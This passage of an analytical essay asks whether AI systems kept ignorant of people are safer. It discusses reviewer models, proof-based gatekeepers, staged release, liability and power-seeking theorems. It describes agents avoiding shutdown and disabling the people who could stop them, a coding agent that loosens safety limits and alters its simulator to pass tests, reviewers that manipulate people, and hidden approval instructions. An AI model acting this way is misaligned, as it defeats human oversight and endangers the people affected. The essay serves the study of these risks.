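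Engineers sometimes speed up ageing by testing a product at high temperature or under extra load. They have to know which stress accelerates the failure, and they may not know this for an unexplained design. For example, heating CFC-12 in a laboratory would have confirmed that it was stable, without showing that ultraviolet light breaks it down in the stratosphere.

### Requiring an explanation

In *Risks of AI-driven product development and strategies for their mitigation* (2025), Göpfert, Weinand and colleagues propose that nobody should accept a design made by an AI system until the people responsible understand it well enough to judge its safety. They want testing as well, since human understanding is fallible. They also suggest being suspicious of features that do nothing for the stated objective, because these may have a harmful second function. On one of Chenna's chips, engineers could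 look for such features by removing pixels one at a time and measuring the effect.

Göpfert and colleagues call their reasoning for this proposal theoretical and ask for empirical research. The history of medicine is partly against them. Bayer began selling aspirin in 1899, but nobody knew how it relieved pain until John Vane worked out the main mechanism in 1971. A ban on unexplained products would have kept it from patients for 70 years. But decades of use had not revealed all of aspirin's risks either. Studies linked it to Reye's syndrome, a rare and often fatal illness in children, only around 1980.

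An explanation of why a design works may also omit the design's other effects. Midgley could explain well why CFCs were stable, and that stability would carry them into the stratosphere. A human-blind system could produce an equally good explanation of its own refrigerant without mentioning the effect on lungs. Requiring an explanation is most useful where a mistake would be severe and hard to reverse. For a phone amplifier, the benefits of an unexplained design probably outweigh the risk.

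### Reviewers that know about people

A second AI system that knows about people could check a human-blind designer's work for hazards. Göpfert and colleagues suggest using such "critique models" to help human reviewers. In one of their examples, a system that considers only waterproofing might coat a rain jacket with toxic "forever chemicals". An engineer who thought about health would reject that coating, and so would an AI reviewer that had read the toxicology research.

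The evidence for this remedy is promising but indirect. Shebl and colleagues conclude that hazard teams need information beyond their members' own experience. The omitted doses were in the hospitals' records, and an AI reviewer with access to those records would very likely have found them. It could also work through every combination of guide word and quantity without getting tired, which would ease the shortage of time. It would help much less with hazards that aren't in any record. Gozel's interval-merging experiment is also a warning that an AI judge can approve a mistake because it makes the same one.

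The reviewer also brings back some of the danger that the designer's ignorance was meant to remove. It has a model of humans, and people will read its reports when they decide what to build. If its goals differ from theirs, it can use that model to reassure them about a bad design or frighten them away from a good one. Kumar and Garrabrant's independent-audit argument, that approval means more when the designer cannot tailor its work to the approver, doesn't address the risk that the reviewer itself manipulates people.

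Reviews can also give the designer information, as Shah pointed out about human oversight. A verdict of pass or fail carries at most one bit, so 1,000 verdicts carry no more than about 125 characters of stored text. A written report on every design would carry far more. Over many rounds, a designer that learns from rejections would find out which kinds of molecule fail review, and so learn something about bodies.

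Developers can limit these effects by restricting what the reviewer may do. A reviewer that can only choose among 1,000 finished designs has about 10 bits of influence, which is enough to pick the most harmful design but much too little to specify a weapon of its own. A single system that both understood people and wrote the designs would have no such limit. The drawback of this restriction is that engineers who see only a verdict do not learn what to fix. Letting the reviewer explain itself to people, who then write new constraints by hand, is more useful but gives it an opportunity to persuade them.

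Göpfert and colleagues add that the designer must not check its own work or alter the requirements, and that designs should not carry hidden messages. If the reviewer is a language model, a component's name or an engraving in a drawing could contain an instruction to approve the design. A strictly human-blind designer would have no reason to write such an instruction, but a person who wanted the design approved might.

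### Proofs about the world

Safeguarded AI, a programme of the British research agency ARIA, aims to replace this kind of judgement with proof wherever possible. In the programme's plan, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) argues that finite tests of an AI system can reveal a problem but give very little confidence that none exists. He proposes a "gatekeeper" that lets a system operate only if a proof shows that the probability of harm stays below an agreed limit.

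Building a gatekeeper takes three kinds of work. Frontier AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world and a specification of what counts as harm in it. Other AI models then search for a proof that the system meets the specification, and a separate program checks the proof. Finally, developers train the system so that such proofs are easier to find. The plan concerns AI systems that control things such as electricity grids, but the same steps could apply to a design.

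Checking a proof is mechanical, so a system that understands people gains nothing from that understanding at this step. This is a real advantage over an AI reviewer that writes reports. The weak point is the model of the world. If ε is the proven limit on harm when the model is right, and δ is the probability that the model is wrong or incomplete, then

P(harm) ≤ ε + δ

With ε at one in a billion and δ at 1%, the total is still about 1%. Dalrymple recognises that everything depends on the model. He says that teams of people must audit it, so he wants it written in a language they can read. But the auditors then face the same problem of discovering hazards. In 1930, they could have approved a model that included kitchens and refrigerators but left out the stratosphere, and someone could then have used it to prove flawlessly that CFCs hurt nobody. Frontier models, which contain a lot of knowledge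 about people, would also help write what the auditors read.

Proof has worked well where the specification can be complete. In 2011 Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah tested compilers, programs that translate source code for a computer to run, and found more than 325 unknown bugs. One compiler, CompCert, had a mathematical proof covering most of its work. The team found bugs in its unproven parts but found no wrong translations in the proven middle section. A compiler's specification defines a correct translation exactly, but nobody has a comparable definition of a harmless chemical. Dalrymple's document reports no results from a working gatekeeper. Dalrymple hopes for a convincing demonstration in at least one narrow field.

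### Releasing a design in stages

A company can also sell a design to a few people first, watch for harm, and then sell it to more. Suppose n people have used it without injury, so that p is probably below 3/n. If the next stage exposes m times as many people, the expected number of injuries is at most

mn × 3/n = 3m

Growing tenfold at each stage therefore limits the expected injuries in the next stage to about 30, whether the current stage has 1,000 users or a million. Going straight from 1,000 users to 100 million would raise that limit to 300,000.

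Vaccines provide good evidence that monitoring can work. RotaShield, a vaccine against a common stomach infection, went on sale in the United States in 1998. In trials, five of about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one of about 4,600 unvaccinated infants had developed a dangerous bowel blockage, a difference that chance could easily explain. In July 1999, less than a year after the vaccine was approved, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended suspending its use because doctors had reported more cases. Later studies estimated the risk at roughly 1 in 10,000. The makers of the next two vaccines against the infection each ran trials with more than 60,000 infants.

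The blockage usually appeared within two weeks and was serious enough for parents to take the child to a hospital. Staged release protects people much less from harm that appears slowly, since the company would have to wait decades between stages. Staged release also assumes that each user runs a separate risk. The damage from CFCs depended on the total amount in the air, so neither the first thousand refrigerators nor the next ten thousand would have had a measurable effect on ozone. Göpfert and colleagues cite economic modelling in which the best rate of adoption is slow at first and then rises. Slow adoption would at least have left less CFC-12 in the air when Molina and Rowland identified the danger.

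Monitoring produces records of injuries to people, and engineers will want the design system to learn from these records. The system will no longer be human-blind if they give it the records themselves, but they can avoid this by turning each lesson into a physical constraint, as safety-code writers do.

### Making somebody pay

Liability gives companies a reason to do all of this. Göpfert and colleagues want named people to be accountable for an AI system's designs, because otherwise those people will be tempted under economic pressure to neglect supervising the system. They warn that responsibility can disappear when many people contribute to a product, or when everyone treats software errors as inevitable and blames the computer.

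The incentive is weaker when compensation is due decades later. At an interest rate of 5%, £100 million due in 40 years costs a company about £14 million today, and the company may not last that long. Johns-Manville, once the largest American asbestos producer, filed for bankruptcy in 1982 because of claims from people who had breathed the fibres decades earlier. Liability pushed manufacturers away from asbestos, but only after people had been exposed.

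The law may also excuse manufacturers for the hazards that reviewers are least able to see. A European Union directive that covers products sold after 9 December 2026 treats software, including AI, as a product. It allows claims for slow injuries for up to 25 years, which is too short for a chemical that causes disease after 30. It also generally lets a manufacturer escape liability by proving that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, so a company cannot rely on the fact that its own design system had no information about people. A company that sold CFCs in 1930 could probably have used the defence successfully.

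## Whether ignorance of people prevents harm to them

Part of the appeal of human-blind systems is the thought that a system cannot harm what it does not know about. As an argument, this has two premises:

1. A system can harm people only by using information about them.
2. A human-blind system has no information about people.

An AI that does not know people exist could still harm them, because harm does not always require information about the victim. Loggers who clear a rainforest can wipe out insects that no biologist has described, and Thomas Midgley chose CFCs as refrigerants without any idea that they would damage the ozone layer. Keeping all information about people out of a capable system would be very difficult, and even if developers managed it, the system could still harm people.

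Targeted harm uses methods that depend on knowing about people, such as deception and coercion. A blackmailer, for example, has to know what the victim fears. Incidental harm occurs when a system pursues some other end without representing the people it harms. A system with no information about people can't, by definition, do targeted harm, but its ignorance doesn't rule out incidental harm.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, quotes an example from Stuart Russell in which people tell a superintelligent system to cure cancer as quickly as possible. Within weeks, it has given everyone alive several tumours so that it can test millions of compounds on them. A human-blind system could not form this plan, because the plan uses people as test subjects. But a human-blind system running a factory to make the compounds could still poison a town's drinking water with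 the waste.

### A dam planner whose maps show no towns

Suppose engineers ask an AI planner where to build a dam for hydroelectric power. Its maps show rivers, rock, rainfall and the height of the land, but no towns. The energy that a reservoir stores is

E = ρgVh

where ρ is the density of water, g the strength of gravity, V the volume of water and h the average height through which it falls to the turbines. For a given height, the planner will look for the valley that holds the most water.

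An AI planner has to choose between two valleys for a reservoir. Each is 10 kilometres long, and a dam would fill either to a width of 2 kilometres and a depth of 50 metres. One has a flat floor and steep sides, so it would hold about a cubic kilometre of water. The other is V-shaped and would hold half as much. The planner chooses the flat-floored valley because it holds more. That valley is also more likely to contain a town, because people like to farm and build on flat land beside rivers. The planner can therefore favour sites where towns are likely without having any preference for flooding them.

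If the planner is a design tool, its ignorance may only delay the work by an afternoon. An engineer lays the plan over an ordinary map, sees the town and marks the flat valley as off limits. The planner can follow this constraint without information about the reason for it, and it proposes the V-shaped valley instead. But a town on a map is among the easiest problems for a reviewer to spot. If the flat valley were empty and the rock above it were likely to slide into the reservoir, the engineer's map would not show the danger.

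If the planner is an agent with its own excavators, it can build the dam and close the gates without anyone's approval. A river carrying 100 cubic metres a second would fill the flat valley in about 116 days. In the agent's model, the water covers soil, timber and brick. The town is not in its calculations, so the agent floods it without ever deciding that electricity matters more.

### Why an agent might push people aside

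The agent floods this town because the town occupies the best site for one project. Many AI researchers think that sufficiently capable agents would tend to displace people whatever the project. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) sets out the usual reasoning. Agents with very different final goals often share intermediate ones, such as improving themselves, staying in operation, preserving their goals and acquiring resources, because these help achieve almost any goal. An agent that stores water and an agent that proves theorems can both use more of the land people live on and the energy and metal they depend on.

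The reasoning holds even if the agent has no information that people exist. The review mentions exceptions, mainly where other agents respond to an agent's goals. For example, an agent might change its goals so that it always honours contracts, because others will then be more willing to deal with it. A human-blind agent has no model of anyone it could make a contract with, so it has no such reason for restraint.

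People are also an obstacle when they can stop an agent. *The Veto Variable* (2026) argues that an agent need not dislike people for this to matter, because anything that can overrule it is a liability to whatever goal it has. A small calculation gives an idea of the size of that liability. If something permanently halts the agent's project with probability q each day, a project that takes n days will finish with probability

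(1 − q)ⁿ

With q at 1% and n at 100, the project finishes about 37% of the time, so preventing the halts is worth up to 63% of the project's value. With q at 0.01%, preventing them is worth only about 1%, and the agent may do better to ignore them. The calculation is the same whether the halts come from people or from storms. *The Veto Variable* concedes that no one can predict what an agent will do from the direction of an incentive without knowing its size.

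Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a mathematical version of the argument in 2021. They understand power as the ability to achieve many different goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which uses the same definition, illustrates the idea with Atari games. Keeping the character alive helps an agent that is trying to finish the game, and it also helps one that only explores out of curiosity. According to Thorstad, Turner and colleagues define an agent's power in state s as

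Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here V*(s) is the most reward the agent can collect from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for being in s, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have.

Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leaves it in one state for good, or enter a room where it can settle in any of three other states. If we assign four different rewards to these states in every possible way, the highest reward falls on a state in the room in three quarters of the cases. Most of the agents we could create this way would therefore avoid shutdown. None of the states contains a person, so removing information about people would not change this result. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that give enough weight to the distant future will also tend to accumulate resources at the expense of any other agents around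 them.

### Doubts about power-seeking

Thorstad thinks these arguments establish much less than their supporters need. Showing that power would help agents with many different goals does not show that they will pursue it, and it is harder still to show that they will pursue it until humanity has permanently lost control. Developers also do not choose an agent's rewards by shuffling, so we can learn little about the agent they build by counting shuffled ones.

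He adds that designers could replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, in which the agent could count sheep forever. If the network were large enough, the same theorem would imply that agents tend to enter it and stay there. Supporters could reply that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as roughly equivalent, but then it is unclear why the number of states should be a reason to expect agents to avoid shutdown.

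Some of Thorstad's other reasons for optimism do not apply to human-blind agents. He would not rob a bank, even for useful money, because he also values fairness, the law and other people's welfare. When he asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model from 2024, whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up cancer research, it refused and gave moral reasons. A human-blind agent has no such values to weigh against the benefit of more resources. Thorstad also cites Dmitri Gallow's argument that removing people could reduce an agent's options by leaving it fewer agents to interact with, but an agent that does not represent people would not count this as a loss.

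Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes a position between the two sides. He finds "at least an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for a wide range of goals, but doubts that it predicts much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power until we know its goals. The claim predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. On this view, the argument gives little reason to fear a dam planner with ten excavators and more reason to fear a behaviorist genie that can deploy nanotechnology. The dam planner still endangers the town even if it never seeks power.

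### Hubinger's assessment

Hubinger accepts a version of the instrumental argument for STEM AI. He thinks people probably would not like a system that did as well as possible at its training task. In the limit, he expects the best STEM AIs to have instrumental goals that put them at odds with humans.

But training may never produce a system like that. Hubinger thinks leaving out models of humans could make such a system significantly easier to prevent. One of his reasons, which Kumar and Garrabrant also give but consider minor, is that a system that represents people is more likely to become an agent itself. This benefit is separate from making deception harder. It would also reduce incidental harm, because a system that never becomes an agent won't build the dam on its own.

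The benefit might not extend to other systems that a STEM AI creates. For example, the dam planner might write a control program that learns from sensors how to operate the gates. The program could learn about the town even though the planner never considered anything outside its engineering problem. Hubinger suggests two safeguards. Developers could try to prevent the system from searching internally for ways to achieve a goal, or they could allow such searches but make them myopic, so that each one chooses its output by a fixed standard and not by the output's later consequences. He is not sure which would be better and has no experiments to support either.

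He also worries about what people will do with the technology. A STEM AI might invent hardware that makes advanced AI much easier to build, but it could not help make the new systems safe, because that work involves thinking about people. The new systems might know a great deal about people, even though the STEM AI did not.

### A theorem about competence

Hubinger's claim about the limit is a judgement, but Henrik Marklund, Alex Infanger and Benjamin Van Roy prove a related result in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. Their result concerns how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely pursue it, whereas Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem concerned attributes missing from an objective.

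A designer's true reward, r*, gives every possible outcome a score between −1 and 1. The designer can't write r* down exactly, so the agent works with an approximation, the proxy reward r̂. The agent knows how the environment will respond to every policy (a complete plan of action) and carries out the one with the highest expected proxy reward. The mutual information I(r*; r̂) measures how many bits of information the proxy gives about the true reward. To specify the proxy, the designer has to send a message of at least about that many bits.

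The definition of catastrophe depends on two baselines. One is V₀, the best expected true reward from an uninformed policy, which uses no information about the environment or the true reward. V₀ roughly represents the world before anyone deploys an AI. As an example of an uninformed policy, Marklund and colleagues describe a humanoid robot controlled by an untrained neural network. The robot falls over and stays there, so it is useless but does little harm.

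The other baseline is an uninformed reward, which is unrelated to what the designer wants. A superintelligent robot that maximized the output of an untrained network, for example, might rearrange the world into something people would not recognise. The best expected true reward in this case is V̄, with a standard deviation of σ̄, and the researchers have in mind situations where both are close to zero. They set a safety threshold V† somewhere from V̄ + σ̄/2 to V₀, and call any result below it catastrophic.

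Under the theorem's conditions, an agent can reach the threshold only if

I(r*; r̂) ≥ D/p

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between two biased coin tosses, with probabilities V† and V̄ + σ̄/2. It depends on how far the threshold is above the result of pursuing an arbitrary objective, and it grows as safe outcomes become rarer. The quantity p is the probability, averaged over possible environments, that a capable agent could bring about the most attainable outcome if it tried. If p is one in a million, the designer has to identify roughly a million safe outcomes to be reasonably sure that one of them is possible.

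The amount of information required could be manageable or enormous. With V† at 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 at 0.001 and p at one in a billion, the bound is about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which a designer could easily send. Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes and that the designer might need to specify millions or billions of outcomes. Nobody has measured these quantities for a real system.

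The theorem's conditions are also strong. The true reward of each outcome must be independent of what the environment makes possible and of the rewards of all other outcomes, so learning that one flooded town is bad gives no information about the next. An extension of the theorem lets the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes, with p now measuring how attainable a whole group is. The researchers argue that this need not help much, but they assume that outcomes in a group are equally attainable in any given environment. A large group would often be more attainable than any one of its members, which would reduce the information the designer needs.

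Even so, in the model, competence can cause a catastrophe that incompetence would not. The researchers imagine a coding agent that maintains software for an electricity grid. Its reward depends on having few outages and passing simulated safety tests. If it acted at random, it would struggle to get a single change accepted. A highly capable version discovers that most outages are protective shutdowns, so it loosens the safety limits that trigger them. It then alters the simulator so that the software still passes the tests. Outages become less frequent, but the risk of a catastrophic blackout rises. The agent could do all of this without modeling the people who rely on the grid.

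### Whether ignorance is the right kind of limit

The theorem's agent knows its true environment, including how people will respond to what it does. A human-blind agent lacks that part of the knowledge, so the theorem does not apply to it directly. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting an agent's capabilities can help. In their model, a limited agent chooses probabilities P for its policies that maximize

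λ × (expected proxy reward) − KL(P‖P₀)

P₀ spreads the probability evenly over the best uninformed policies, and KL measures how far P departs from P₀. A small λ therefore keeps the agent close to harmless behaviour. If some of those policies may really be better than others, then however little information the designer can provide, some proxy and some value of λ give a better expected result than V₀. The researchers call this Goldilocks' Law.

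Developers limit capabilities by stopping training early or by keeping a system close to an earlier version of itself. Marklund and colleagues interpret both methods as restricting the information the system acquires about its environment. Human-blindness also restricts that information, so it might seem to provide the protection their theorem describes.

I don't think the analogy holds. In the dam example, the agent's objective depends only on the physical results of its plan. If nothing people do changes those results, knowing about people would not improve the agent's predictions of them. The human-blind agent could then choose the same plan as an agent that knew everything, and do the same harm. Ignorance makes the agent less competent only where people interfere, for example by opening the dam's gates.

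The limit in Goldilocks' Law also restricts everything the agent does. Human-blindness leaves the agent free to optimize as hard as it can in physics and engineering, which are the abilities it needs to flood a valley. Unlike an untrained network, which is harmless because it can't carry out any plan, a human-blind agent can carry out a very good one. It lacks only the facts about people that would count against the plan.

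The researchers' other remedy is to keep updating the proxy while the agent works. The designer can give feedback, the agent can ask about outcomes it is unsure of, and it can learn from its surroundings what the designer wants. A human-blind agent could use feedback if engineers turned each correction into a physical constraint. But it has no reason to ask whether anyone objects to flooding a valley, and if it learned what the designer wants, it would no longer be ignorant of people.

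### Noticing the harm and stopping it

If human-blind agents are less competent only where people interfere, the case for them depends on people being able to interfere. The best defence of these systems is that their ignorance keeps interference possible. An agent that cannot predict people can't time its work for when they are asleep, assure the mayor that the water will stop at the churchyard, or work out which official to bribe. In the flat valley, the water rises by about 43 centimetres a day, so the townspeople see it and somebody cuts the power to the gates.

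Let h be the harm that an agent does each day, d the number of days before people notice it, and s the number of days they then need to stop it. If L is the harm that continues after they have stopped the agent, the total is

H = h(d + s) + L

An agent that understands people can make d longer by hiding what it does, and s longer by resisting. With a human-blind agent, d and s depend mainly on the physical situation and on how closely people are watching. This is a large advantage when the danger is a slow, visible flood, and it may protect the town more than any knowledge of people that would help the agent avoid flooding it.

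The defence is much weaker when h is large. In October 1963 a mountainside slid into the reservoir behind the Vajont dam in Italy, and the wave that went over the dam killed about 2,000 people, most of them within minutes. The dam's builders knew the slope was moving, but once it gave way nobody in the valley had time to do anything. If a human-blind agent caused such a slide, its inability to lie would make no difference.

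Other harms continue after people stop their cause, so L is large. A human-blind agent that released a gas as long-lived as CFC-12 would not resist being switched off, but the gas would already be in the atmosphere.

Finally, d can be long even when nobody is hiding anything. When a reservoir floods soil and plants, bacteria can convert mercury in them into methylmercury, which builds up in fish. After Hydro-Québec flooded large areas of northern Quebec around 1980, mercury levels in some fish increased several-fold, and Cree communities that depended on fishing were exposed to it. Only laboratory tests could reveal the mercury. An honest agent with a model of human bodies might have warned people to test the fish, while a human-blind agent could predict the chemical reaction and still have no reason to mention it.

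### Learning from interference

The defence also assumes that the agent remains ignorant while people keep interfering. Suppose the agent has a backup power supply, so that the townspeople have to open the gates by hand, and they do this every day after the agent closes them. The agent considers two explanations. A mechanical fault would open the gates on 10% of days, while something working against the agent would open them on 90%. At first it treats the second explanation as a million times less likely. Each day that the gates open multiplies the odds by nine, so after a week they are

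9⁷ / 1,000,000 ≈ 4.8

or nearly five to one in favour of something working against it. These numbers are invented, but they show that even a very strong initial assumption may not last long against regular interference.

Designers could try to keep the idea of an opponent out of the agent's possible explanations. The agent might still learn that closed gates reopen within a day unless it welds them shut. It would then weld them, for the same reason it would replace a rusty bolt. People could no longer reopen the gates to stop the flood, even though the agent had never formed the idea of a person.

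The agent might later learn that the gates open only after small warm objects come up the eastern road, and so block the road. It would then have information that lets it predict what people do, so it would no longer be human-blind, even if nothing in it corresponded to the word "person". Trapping people in the valley would also begin to resemble targeted harm, since the method depends on a regularity in their behaviour. The agent would have to learn far more to lie to them, but it may not need to lie if it can already keep them away from the gates.

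People can slow this learning by making their first intervention a complete and final shutdown, which gives the agent almost no data. A hundred small corrections would give it a hundred observations. Restarting the agent from a saved state, as Drexler proposed for his specialists, would also erase what it had inferred. Both methods require a working way to shut the agent down, and the agent may already have removed it for an engineering reason, such as to stop a switch from interrupting the pumps.

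### Whether the real fault lies deeper

A commenter on Arbital's behaviorist genie entry questions the whole approach, finding it hard to imagine that developers would nearly solve the problem of controlling an AI and then have trouble when it starts thinking about people. The commenter calls such a failure a "super scary bug", a sign of something deeply wrong that would probably cause harm in some way.

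An agent that would turn against people as soon as it learned about them seems to have goals that are already incompatible with their safety. Keeping it ignorant would hide the conflict without removing it, and the agent could still harm people unknowingly, for example by flooding a town. Developers might also mistake its good behaviour for evidence that its goals were safe.

Proponents can reply that they never meant ignorance to be the only safeguard. According to Arbital's entry, a behaviorist genie would probably still need most of the theory of safe task-directed AI, including ways to make an AI accept correction, but the restriction could make the rest of the work significantly easier. Engineers often add a barrier against faults they hope do not exist, and a barrier that holds for a year may give them time to find the fault. This is a reasonable case for using ignorance as an extra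 precaution, but not for relying on it.

The objection is weaker against a design tool. If a tool recommends flooding a flat valley because its maps show no towns there, the maps may be its only flaw. Adding the towns and a constraint against flooding them would then make its next recommendation safer, and the tool would have no hidden hostility for the new information to bring out.

Developers could look for a deeper fault by running a copy of an agent in a sealed simulation and telling it about people. If its plans became more dangerous, they would know not to deploy the original. If its plans stayed the same or improved, that would be weaker evidence, because an agent that understands people may also realize it is being tested.
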